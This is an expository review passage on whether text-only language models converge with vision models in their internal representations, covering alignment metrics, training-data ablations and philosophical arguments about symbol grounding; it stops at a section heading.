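When a model draws by writing code, the result depends on its skill with coordinates as well as its knowledge of the world. Researchers can avoid relying on that skill by comparing models' internal states. They give captions to a text-only model and the matching pictures to a vision model, then check whether captions that produce similar activations belong to pictures that also produce similar activations. If the vision model learned from images alone, neither model has processed the other's kind of data, so any agreement must come from what text and images both record about the world.

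### The hypothesis and the argument for it

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this agreement grows as models improve. They hypothesized that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the same world behind them.

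"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the internal representations of different models to converge. Few representations suit many tasks at once, so models that do more tasks have fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should stop large models from settling on different complicated ones.

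To work out what the models would converge on, Huh and colleagues imagine a simplified world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and one sentence. A model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. The ideal model of this kind arranges observations a and b so that

similarity of a and b = log [P(a, b) ÷ P(a)P(b)] + constant

The logarithm is pointwise mutual information, the measure of association behind many static word vectors. Suppose rain occurs in 10 per cent of time windows, lightning in 2 per cent, and both in 1.6 per cent. Their pointwise mutual information is log(0.016 ÷ (0.10 × 0.02)) = log 8, or about 2.1. In this example, pictures of rain and lightning occur together as often as sentences about them, so the value is the same for both, and a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarity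 structure.

Real text and images don't correspond one to one, because many sentences can describe the same photograph and some, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", describe no particular photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that two models' representations can match only as far as their data contain the same information. Reporting bias can also make some associations, such as green with bananas, stronger in text than in photographs. In a small check on real data, the team found that an arrangement of colours based on which ones occur together in photographs roughly matched the arrangement in language models.

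### Counting shared neighbours

The measure in most of this research is the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. For each picture, researchers find the k other pictures whose activations are most similar to its own. They do the same for its caption among the other captions, and count how many items are in both lists:

score = average over all pairs of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

Take five invented pairs and, to keep the distances easy to check, suppose that each model places them along a line.

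| Pair | Position by picture | Position by caption | Two nearest by picture | Two nearest by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cat on a sofa | 0 | 0 | B, C | B, C | 2 |
| B: dog on a sofa | 1 | 1 | A, C | C, A | 2 |
| C: dog on a beach | 2.5 | 1.9 | D, B | B, A | 1 |
| D: boat on a beach | 3.5 | 5 | C, E | E, C | 2 |
| E: boat in a harbour | 5.5 | 6 | D, C | D, C | 2 |

The nearest neighbour comes first in each list. With k = 2, the models share nine neighbours out of ten, so the score is 0.9. With k = 1, only A and E have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score is 0.4. For example, the nearest neighbour of the dog on the beach is the boat on the beach in the vision model, but the other dog in the language model.

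Unrelated models would also share some neighbours by chance, so a score is hard to interpret without k and the number of pairs, n. The expected score for unrelated models is k ÷ (n − 1), which is 0.5 for k = 2 in this example and 0.25 for k = 1. The two models' lists therefore match well on which items are roughly alike, but only slightly better than chance on which is most alike. With k = 4, every list would contain all the other items and the score would be 1 for any two models.

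### The original test

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set k to 10, so chance would give a score of about 0.01. The text-only language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The researchers averaged each language model's activations over the tokens in each caption. They then compared every layer of the language model with every layer of the vision model and reported the best match.

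Scores rose roughly linearly with how accurately a language model predicted web text. They were higher with CLIP, the vision model researchers used to grade drawings, but CLIP had learned from captions. DINOv2 is a better test because Meta trained it on images without labels or captions. Longer and more detailed captions also raised the scores, as one would expect if short captions leave out much of what a picture contains.

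The highest score was only 0.16, which means that, on average, fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the missing agreement is mostly noise or a real difference between the models.

### Maps from pictures to words

Another approach is to translate one model's activations into the other's. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected vision models to GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They left both models unchanged and trained only a single linear map that turns the vision model's activations for a picture into lists of numbers that GPT-J can take in place of tokens. Given the translated picture and the words "A picture of", GPT-J wrote a caption.

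The researchers compared three vision models. BEIT had been trained only to fill in hidden parts of images, a second model to sort photographs into named categories, and CLIP on full captions. All three conveyed visual properties, such as an animal's size, to GPT-J about equally well, but BEIT was worse at conveying the exact category. With BEIT, GPT-J might describe a large animal but call a hippo an elephant. With the other two, the captions were about as good as those from systems in which the models themselves had also been trained on the task.

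Merullo and colleagues conclude that text-only and vision models organise concepts in similar ways. However, the map between them was trained on a large collection of captioned pictures, and for BEIT it has about four million weights, which convert 1,024 numbers into 4,096. The map itself may therefore have learned part of the correspondence. Like a linear probe, it can also use only the directions in the activations that help and ignore most of the other variation. GPT-J also adds detail of its own, and if it recognises a beach, it may mention a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text.

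In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) compared four families of text-only models (BERT, GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2) with three kinds of vision model, concept by concept. The language models' arrangement of concepts partially converged towards that of the vision models. The degree of convergence depended on how common a word was, how many meanings it had and how widely a concept's representations were spread.

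The most demanding version of this comparison uses no image-text pairs. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged a vision model's output over many pictures of each category and a language model's output over many descriptions of it. They then hid the category labels and matched the two sets of averages using only the similarities within each set, as Kawakita and colleagues had done with colours.

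The number of possible pairings grows extremely fast with the number of categories. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, and a leading commercial program fails with fewer than 30 categories. Schnaus and colleagues therefore wrote a more efficient search method and a procedure for choosing sets of categories that are likely to match. Across 33 vision models and 27 language models, they found correct pairings at rates well above chance in many cases. They also built a simple image classifier without any labelled pictures.

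These successes come from small and favourable problems. Accuracy varied greatly with the choice of categories, and averaging removes all differences between pictures of the same category. The study can therefore test whether both models place cats closer to dogs than to aeroplanes, but not whether they agree about two photographs of cats. Schnaus and colleagues also found that agreement falls steadily as the correct pairing is shuffled, even for networks with random weights, so some of the agreement comes from the data without any learning.

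### Scores that rise with model size

The trend in the original test could have a statistical cause, because larger models produce longer activations and have more layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined both effects. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' similarities for all pairs of items at once. Even for random activations, CKA is above zero and grows with d ÷ n, where d is the length of each activation and n is the number of items. For a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, tested on 1,024 captions, d ÷ n is 8. The number of layers matters because researchers report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. A language model with 80 layers and a vision model with 40 have 3,200 such pairs, and any of them could score high by chance.

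The remedy is to measure what luck produces. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each belongs to a random picture, recalculate the scores for all pairs of layers and keep the best. After many shuffles, they take the threshold that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. The corrected score is

(score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

or 0 if the score is below the threshold. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.43. Both corrected scores are about 0.12, so the large model's apparent advantage was an effect of its size.

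The team applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the same Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language models' strength fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlations for other measures that compare whole spaces fell similarly. The mutual nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation with strength stayed near 0.85. This score is much less sensitive to model size because its chance level depends on k and n rather than on the length of the activations.

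Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours. They found no agreement between models on the exact distances, even among close neighbours. They regard their hypothesis as a refinement of the original, since two models with the same overall layout must have the same neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole space and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers the whole space without using distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counts how many links the two models share.

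In the example with the cat, dogs and boats, the shortest links are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E for both the vision model's pictures and the language model's captions, so the overlap is complete. But the lengths differ, and the link between the dog on the beach and the boat on the beach is 1 for the pictures and 3.1 for the captions.

In real models, the overlap of links survived correction for chance and generally rose with the models' strength. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. When they also required distances to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. They gave each shared link the weight

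exp(−|log(a ÷ b)| ÷ τ)

where a and b are its rescaled lengths in the two models. With τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other counts half. With τ = 0.01, a difference of 1 per cent reduces the weight to 0.37, and a difference of 5 per cent reduces it to less than 0.01. The strictest setting, 0.0001, tolerates practically no difference. Two models of the same kind might fail such a test as well, so the results at the strict settings say little about language and vision in particular.

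### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

All these tests use only about a thousand pairs, so an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. For example, a picture of a sports car may have a lorry as its neighbour because the set contains no other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. The table gives the scores for DINOv2 and the text-only OpenLLaMA.

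| Collection searched | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million web pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

In a large collection, both models find better neighbours, but different ones. The vision model may find a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model may find a caption about the same make of car. Some of the drop in the score could come from the change of source, because captions from the general web may be worse than those from Wikipedia. But the score had already dropped sharply with one million Wikipedia pairs.

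A score of 0.008 with 15 million items is still about 12,000 times the score expected by chance, whereas 0.135 with 1,024 items is only about 14 times. Koepke and colleagues consider this irrelevant, because models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. When the number of neighbours (k) grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent, the score remained stable. The ten neighbours used with 1,024 items are also about 1 per cent. They therefore think that the original test and the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues both measure broad categories.

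Pairs of models of the same kind, either two language models or two vision models, still scored much higher in the large collections, at 0.35 to 0.62. This comparison is somewhat unfair, however, because two language models receive identical captions and so both lack any detail the caption omits. A vision model and a language model can disagree simply because the caption doesn't mention something visible in the image, such as a car's pose.

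Vision and language models could disagree because the text leaves out information in the image, or because the models organise the same information differently. To separate these explanations, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini describe photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labelled categories, in up to 500 words each. Agreement between vision and language models rose with description length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. The next table compares this agreement with the agreement between vision models.

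| What the measure compares | Vision and language, as a share of vision and vision |
|---|---|
| Main directions of variation (CKA) | 83–92% |
| Order of distances between all photographs | 51–58% |
| Order of distances within a category | 77–85% |

Koepke and colleagues found that the two models' distances matched best when they used only the three strongest patterns in the activations. The rank correlation was then 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added weaker patterns. The weaker patterns also appear in other models of the same kind, so they aren't noise. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently.

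The last row of the table doesn't fit this conclusion well. Distances within a category are the finest detail in the study, yet text-only models come closer there to matching the agreement among vision models than they do across all photographs. Perhaps vision models also agree less with each other within a category, which would make their level of agreement easier to match. Either way, the ImageNet results are less one-sided than those for the large collections, where agreement collapsed.

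In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025) paired photographs with correct captions, unrelated captions and near misses, such as a caption that mentions a blue ball when the ball is red. For three text-only models, correct captions scored clearly higher than unrelated ones on four measures of alignment, but near misses scored almost as high as correct captions. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the measures, which they say respond mainly to overall meaning. This is plausible, because swapping one word in every caption barely changes which captions are alike.

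Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued with stronger language models. They fitted a line to the scores of the models that Huh and colleagues had used and checked whether it predicted the scores of newer models. When they measured strength by tests of knowledge, mathematics and logic, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, so the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average. The newer models' agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. With measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the line still had some predictive value (R² of 0.30 and 0.49).

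### Cleaner captions and another way to train

The levelling off may be partly due to the Wikipedia captions, many of which are short and say little about the picture. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on several sets of captions. They correlated the scores of 21 language models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the models' agreement with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They treat all 21 as text-only.

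| Captions | Correlation between MMLU and agreement |
|---|---|
| DOCCI (long and detailed, written by people) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| CC3M (short, written by a model) | 0.26 |

The trend held when another model cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain it. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists in newer models when captions are clean and informative. But with only 21 models, the margin of error for the Wikipedia figure runs from about 0.03 to 0.74, so the contrast with DOCCI is only suggestive. Agreement also rose with scores on science questions but had no significant link with scores on mathematics problems, which depend less on knowing what things are like.

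With good captions, agreement between text-only and vision models exceeded 0.3, about twice the highest score in the original test. It was also higher than the agreement between CLIP's picture and text halves, which its developers had trained to match. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so their results concern the broad similarities that Koepke and colleagues accept, and don't show whether the trend would hold among a million well-described pictures.

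Low agreement may also reflect how language models learn. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a 109-million-parameter text model on texts that accompany images on the web. The model learned to give similar representations to two texts about the same scene while keeping representations spread out overall, rather than to predict the next token. It scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test with DINOv2. The best language model they evaluated, the text-only Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154 with 660 times as many parameters.

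The training method matters as well as the kind of text. A model trained to predict the next token in the same texts needed 900 million examples to score 0.111, while the new method reached 0.109 with 21.6 million. The small model also did better at matching without pairs. On a set of 100 ImageNet categories, it ranked the correct one in its top five for 64 per cent of pictures, compared with at most 56 per cent for language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

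Balestriero and LeCun explain the advantage with a theorem. Suppose a vision model learns from pairs of pictures and a text model from pairs of texts, and the pairs link the same scenes in both cases. The two models then solve the same mathematical problem. If all solutions to that problem are rotations of one another, the models must learn the same layout, possibly rotated. Two captions of one scene differ in wording, so a text model trained on such pairs learns to ignore wording. The beginning and end of a document share style and vocabulary as well as a subject, so a model that predicts the next token has to represent all three.

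The theorem assumes that every observation fully determines its scene, which captions don't. The small model was trained only on text, but the pairing told it which texts described the same scene. Ordinary text doesn't provide this, and it gave the model some information about the world beyond the words. Even so, the result distinguishes what text contains from what next-token prediction extracts from it, which earlier studies had not separated. Text can contain more of the structure that vision models find than next-token prediction extracts, so poor agreement in a language model doesn't by itself show that the information was missing from its training data.

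### What would separate the two views

Both sides accept that the internal spaces of text-only and vision models are similar at the level of broad categories, well beyond chance, and that those of models of the same kind are much more similar. They disagree about whether finer similarity grows as language models improve, and whether the remaining gap comes from poor captions, the way language models are trained, or a lasting difference between language and vision.

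No study so far combines a large image collection with good captions. A decisive test would use about a million varied pictures with careful human-written descriptions, keep k at 10, and compare several generations of text-only models with the same vision model. Scores that rose steadily with the strength of the language models would support convergence in detail. If they stayed flat while scores for the nearest 1 per cent rose, Koepke and colleagues would be right that the convergence is only coarse. Including the small model of Balestriero and LeCun would show whether its advantage extends to fine detail.

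The test would also need a fairer standard than two language models that process the same caption. Two people could describe each picture independently, and researchers could measure how often both descriptions have the same neighbours in one language model. If this score were 0.02 among a million pictures, a score of 0.015 between pictures and captions would be close to the most any model could achieve from such descriptions. If it were 0.4, a score of 0.015 would suggest that the models differ in how they organise the descriptions' content.

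## Changing the training data to see what text contributes

Existing vision and language models differ in size, design, training method and data, so a gap between their abilities has many possible causes. Researchers who train the models themselves can change one of these factors at a time. They can train two otherwise identical models on different kinds of text, or on the same text with and without pictures. If the models' abilities then differ by more than chance would explain, the data must be responsible. Few laboratories can afford to train a large model dozens of times, so most of these experiments use small ones.

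### Text first, pictures later

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, ran more than 100 experiments of this kind. They first trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on text alone. They then connected each one to a vision encoder, a model that turns a picture into lists of numbers. Using a million captioned pictures, they trained a small connecting network to convert those numbers into input for the language model. Finally, they trained the combined model on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which came with pictures.

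The last two steps were the same in the main comparisons, so differences in how well the models answered questions about pictures should come from the text they learned from. However, the finished models are no longer text-only, so their scores measure how well text prepares a model to use pictures. This is less direct evidence of what the model knew before those steps.

The team used 16 public tests in four groups: general questions about photographs, questions that need scientific or mathematical knowledge, reading text and charts in images, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial layout. Scores generally rose with larger models and more training text. Scores for reading text in images depended more on the model's size than on the amount of training text.

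To compare kinds of text, the researchers trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. The best vision-centric scores, all above 42 per cent, came from models trained on text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text that describes visible things, such as writing about art and food. Models trained on ordinary web pages did best on general questions and on reading text in images.

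The researchers then had another language model label passages from a pool of 300 billion tokens as reasoning, visual description, both or neither. They varied the share of each in the training data. Scores rose as the share of reasoning text increased to 75 per cent. A little visual description helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. In a finer search, the best mixture had about 60 per cent reasoning and 15 per cent visual description, and its scores averaged 32.7. With the same share of reasoning, the average was 31.9 for 5 per cent visual description and 31.6 for 30 per cent.

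These differences are small, with all 30 mixtures in the search scoring between 30.7 and 32.7. The team used the same random seed throughout, so nobody knows how much retraining a mixture with a different seed would change its score, and the broad trend is more convincing than the exact optimum.

### Separating reasoning from perception

Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model a general ability to reason, which it can apply to pictures, and, separately, a weaker preparation for perceiving what is in them. They first cite correlations across 105 models. Scores on general questions correlated with scores on reading text in images at 0.37, and knowledge scores correlated with vision-centric scores at 0.33. Correlations between the two pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. But even at 0.37, tests that supposedly measure the same ability share only about 14% of their variance.

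Tests with different vision encoders give stronger evidence. More reasoning text improved the reasoning-heavy scores in nearly the same way with all three encoders, while the perception scores followed no common pattern. In the final training step, removing perception examples hurt scores on general questions and reading the most, while removing reasoning examples had smaller effects. The full collection had three times as many perception examples as reasoning examples, which may account for part of the difference.

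Models trained on more reasoning about code wrote longer explanations of their answers. The average length was 8 words for models trained on no code reasoning and 53 words for models trained on nothing else. The share of explanations that another language model judged logically sound rose from 4.5 to only 9.5 per cent, and some of the extra length may just be imitation of the step-by-step style of text about code.

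The largest test used two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. One received the data mixture that had worked best for language tasks, and the other received a "balanced" mixture with more reasoning text (52 per cent instead of 33) and less visual description (15 per cent instead of 22). The last column shows the balanced model after an extra round of training on questions about pictures, with the pictures left out.

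| Test group | Language mixture | Balanced mixture | Balanced, with practice without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 46.9 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Knowledge | 28.4 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.5 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| Vision-centric | 46.3 | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| All tests | 37.3 | 38.6 | 39.6 |

The balanced mixture did better in every group, but the gains don't fit the theory well. If reasoning text mainly improves visual reasoning, the knowledge and vision-centric groups should have gained the most. They gained 0.7 and 0.3 points, while general questions and reading gained 2.7 and 2.1. The balanced mixture also contained three times as much encyclopedia text, so the reasoning text may not be the cause of the gains.

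The last column shows that practice without pictures raised the knowledge score by more than two points, probably because the model got better at guessing answers from the questions. The score for reading text in images, where answers are hard to guess, fell. Some of what text contributes to "visual" scores is therefore skill at answering questions without the image.

### The same model with and without images

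A more direct approach is to compare a text-only model with one that also learned from images, testing both on text alone. Early results favoured the models trained with images. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) compared BERT and other text-only models with the text-processing halves of CLIP and FLAVA, which had learned from captioned pictures. The models had to rate how concrete 14,562 nouns are and name the usual colours and shapes of things, such as the ocean's colour or a corn chip's shape. The models trained with images did better on these tasks, even against much larger text-only models, but worse on language tasks with no visual content.

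The compared models had also learned from different text. CLIP's captions describe what is visible in a picture, whereas most of BERT's training text does not. CLIP's advantage could therefore come from the captions, and a text-only model trained on the same captions might have it too.

Later studies avoid this problem by comparing a language model with a version of itself that was further trained on images. This also avoids the difficulty with Qihui Xu's study of word ratings, where the models trained on images were also newer. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such pairs. Each model read a written description of a scene and answered yes-or-no questions about it. If the description mentioned a dog, a question might ask about a mammal or an animal instead, so the model had to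 know what kind of thing a dog is.

The version trained on images did better in six of the seven pairs. But when Qin and colleagues asked directly whether, say, a cat is a feline, the two models in most pairs scored about equally well. The similarity structures of their concepts were also nearly identical, with correlations of 0.95 or more. Qin and colleagues conclude that the text-only models already had the knowledge, and that training on images made models better at using it.

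This improvement may not require images. Training on images usually includes a lot of practice at answering short questions about scenes, and in Han and colleagues' experiment, practice without pictures also raised scores. Researchers could isolate the effect of the images by giving the text-only model the same questions with written descriptions in place of the pictures.

*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) uses a task where a mental picture should help. The model receives a shuffled list of lines, each given by the coordinates of its ends, and has to count the rectangles and trapeziums they form. Both shapes have four sides, so counting sides is not enough. For example, if one line runs 4 units across and 2 up from a corner, and another runs 1 unit back and 2 up from the same corner, the right angle between them is obvious in a picture. It can also be calculated from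 the coordinates, because 4 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 0.

Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, which were trained on images, did well when shown the picture. When given only the coordinates, they did about as badly as Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, the text-only models they are based on. Probes found some information about the shapes in all four models' activations, more than in untrained networks, but no more in the models trained on images than in the text-only ones.

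Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL to produce the same activations from the coordinates alone as it would with the picture. The training included no counting questions, but the model got better at counting, even in scenes more complex than those it had trained on. So a model can still improve at this task after text-only training and ordinary training on images.

These pairs all start from a model that had already learned from text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with an equal amount of video, captioned pictures or both. Adding video without captions made the model slightly better at predicting new web text and slightly worse on a second collection of text. Adding captioned pictures made it somewhat worse on both, which the team attributes to the captions' unusual style.

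Pictures therefore seem to help little in predicting ordinary text. But this measure averages over every word, and few words depend on how something looks, so a model could learn the colours of a thousand objects from video with hardly any effect on the average. The network also had separate components for text and images in each layer, which may have limited what one could learn from the other.

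Text helped with images more than images helped with text. When Tong and colleagues added text to a fixed amount of visual training, the model generated pictures that matched their descriptions better. By contrast, *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) found that training a model of about half a billion parameters on text first did not improve the pictures it generated, even when this was additional training. The order of training may matter, because Tong and colleagues' models learned from text and images together.

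### Taking away sight or language

Another way to find out what text contributes is to remove components from a working system. In *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data*, Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had models sort photographs into 86 categories, such as crab or necklace. GPT-4 with image input was right 90.1 per cent of the time. GPT-4 without image input received only three labelled examples per category and the tags that people had attached to each photograph online, with the category's name removed, and it was right 69.8 per cent of the time.

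The team then replaced the category names with invented words, so that GPT-4 could learn a category only from its three examples. Accuracy fell to 37.0 per cent, so much of the earlier score had come from what GPT-4 already knew about crabs and necklaces. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have acquired some of that knowledge from images. The people who wrote the tags had also seen the photographs. The experiment therefore shows how well a model performs when given someone else's description of a scene, not what it can learn from text alone.

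Text can teach a model about location because captions often name the place in a photograph, while a photograph of a street rarely shows which country it is in. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of vision models to predict where photographs had been taken. The average R² was mostly below 0.3 for models trained on images alone, but exceeded 0.4 for larger models that had also learned from text. In the closest comparison, MetaCLIP, with 600 million parameters, beat a vision-only model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same dataset.

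### Asking a model to imagine seeing

Knowledge can also be present in a text-only model without affecting its activations until a prompt elicits it. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tested this by changing the prompt instead of the training. They gave picture captions to Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, and asked it to imagine seeing what each caption described, to imagine hearing it, or simply to continue. They averaged the model's activations over the 128 tokens it generated and compared them with DINOv2's, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

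Writing a continuation raised the score even without an instruction, and the instruction to see raised it further. The instruction to hear lowered the score but brought the activations closer to those of a model trained on sounds. One caption described *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice in an omelette. Without the instruction to see, Qwen3 wrote mainly about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka. With it, Qwen3 described the rice, egg and toppings, and the neighbours were other plates of food.

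The instruction worked only through the text Qwen3 wrote. When the researchers took activations from the prompt alone, adding the instruction lowered the score. Rewriting the continuations without sensory words also lowered it. Adding ten random visual words to the captions lowered it too, so the details had to suit the scene. Studies that take activations from a caption in a single pass therefore underestimate how much a text-only model knows about appearance.

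The added details are still guesses about what such scenes usually look like. Qwen3 can infer that fried rice comes with egg, but not which way the plate faces in the photograph. The guesses can also be wrong. For a map of a place on Mars called Suess, the instruction to see led Qwen3 to speculate about Dr. Seuss, and the match with DINOv2 got worse.

Instructing Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene had a small practical benefit. When the model answered questions about pictures from written captions alone, the instruction raised its accuracy from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent, or 55 more correct answers out of 2,334. Performance on tasks such as calculation and translation did not improve.

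### What filtering leaves behind

The training experiments would be more conclusive if researchers could remove all visual information from a text. Han and colleagues' labelling model classed 27 per cent of passages from web pages as visual description, along with 34 per cent from literature and 4 per cent from code. But it labelled each 1,024-token passage by its main content, so a news story that mentions a yellow taxi in passing could count as non-visual. Code that draws a wheel or centres a button could count only as reasoning, although it specifies positions and sizes. Some of the benefit credited to reasoning may therefore come from spatial information.

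Even a perfect filter would leave indirect clues. Words about ripening, fruit bowls and smoothies may suggest a banana's colour, just as other seasonal words kept the months arranged in a circle. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a fruit and adding a known number of sentences about it to the training text, some stating its colour and others only hinting at it. They could then measure how many of each kind a model needs to answer questions about the colour correctly.

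The experiment would have to include large models, because results from small ones can reverse. After 50 billion tokens, Han and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model trained on the balanced mixture was slightly worse at language tasks than the one trained on the language mixture. In the trillion-token test with larger models, the balanced mixture also started behind, but it overtook the language mixture after about 600 billion tokens.

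## Whether structure learned from text amounts to grounded meaning

*Grounding* is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for. Even if researchers found a complete map of the Earth and an exact copy of human colour space inside a text-only model, philosophers would still disagree about whether its word "red" meant red. Researchers who build such systems disagree too. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

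### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which a learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad was criticising programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. A language model computes with lists of numbers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think it faces much the same problem.

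Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, applies the argument to GPT-4, which he treats as a purely verbal system. He distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and action, from indirect grounding, through descriptions. Someone who has never seen a flamingo can learn the word from "a tall pink wading bird", provided they already know what "pink" and "bird" stand for. Harnad and his co-workers calculated that about 1,000 well-chosen words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But a learner has to acquire those 1,000 words by some means other than description, and a text-only model has no such means. In Harnad's view, it therefore lacks even indirect grounding, and its words, like a dictionary's, have meaning only for readers whose own words are already grounded.

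The calculation shows that definitions can't be the source of all meaning, but not that the other source must be the senses. Harnad's opponents dispute that premise.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a similar argument in 2020. In it, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the islanders discuss, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Its replies may be convincing, but it connects "coconut" only with other signals and could not pick out a coconut.

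Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to achieve. Text contains only the form, so they conclude that learning to predict it "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", in a passage that Pavlick quotes. They also predicted that the octopus in their thought experiment would fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction now looks wrong, since language models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. But the argument doesn't depend on the prediction. If meaning requires something that text lacks, a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however well it does on tests.

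The definition is open to challenge. Pavlick cites the example of someone who invents a private notation to solve a problem. The symbols mean something to their inventor, even though the inventor does not intend to communicate with anyone.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists, and they understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one, such as a stamp made of glass or sold only as a code on a screen. Something is a stamp, roughly, if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on its relations to "pay", "letter" and "deliver", and philosophers call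 this network of relations the word's *conceptual role*.

Text can teach conceptual roles because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which gravity causes. They treat reference as an optional part of a conceptual role. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns language only from intercepted messages, has some parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what coconuts look like. Similarly, people had only part of the role of "water" before they knew its chemical composition.

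If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the probes and similarity comparisons provide direct evidence about meaning, because they measure how a model's internal states relate to each other. Their theory works best for words like "stamp" and "treaty". For "coconut" or "red", a model's inability to identify the object or color seems a more serious gap.

A bolder reply is that structure can close this gap too. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who used matching structures to answer the octopus argument. Suppose the octopus finds a crate of uncaptioned photographs. If the pictures resemble each other in the same pattern as the words do, the octopus could line up the two patterns and work out which pictures show coconuts. Schnaus and colleagues similarly matched categories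 between vision and language models without labels. Pavlick adds that if such a mapping preserved every concept and relation, any computation with grounded concepts could in principle give the same result with the ungrounded ones.

### Newman's objection and a circle of colours

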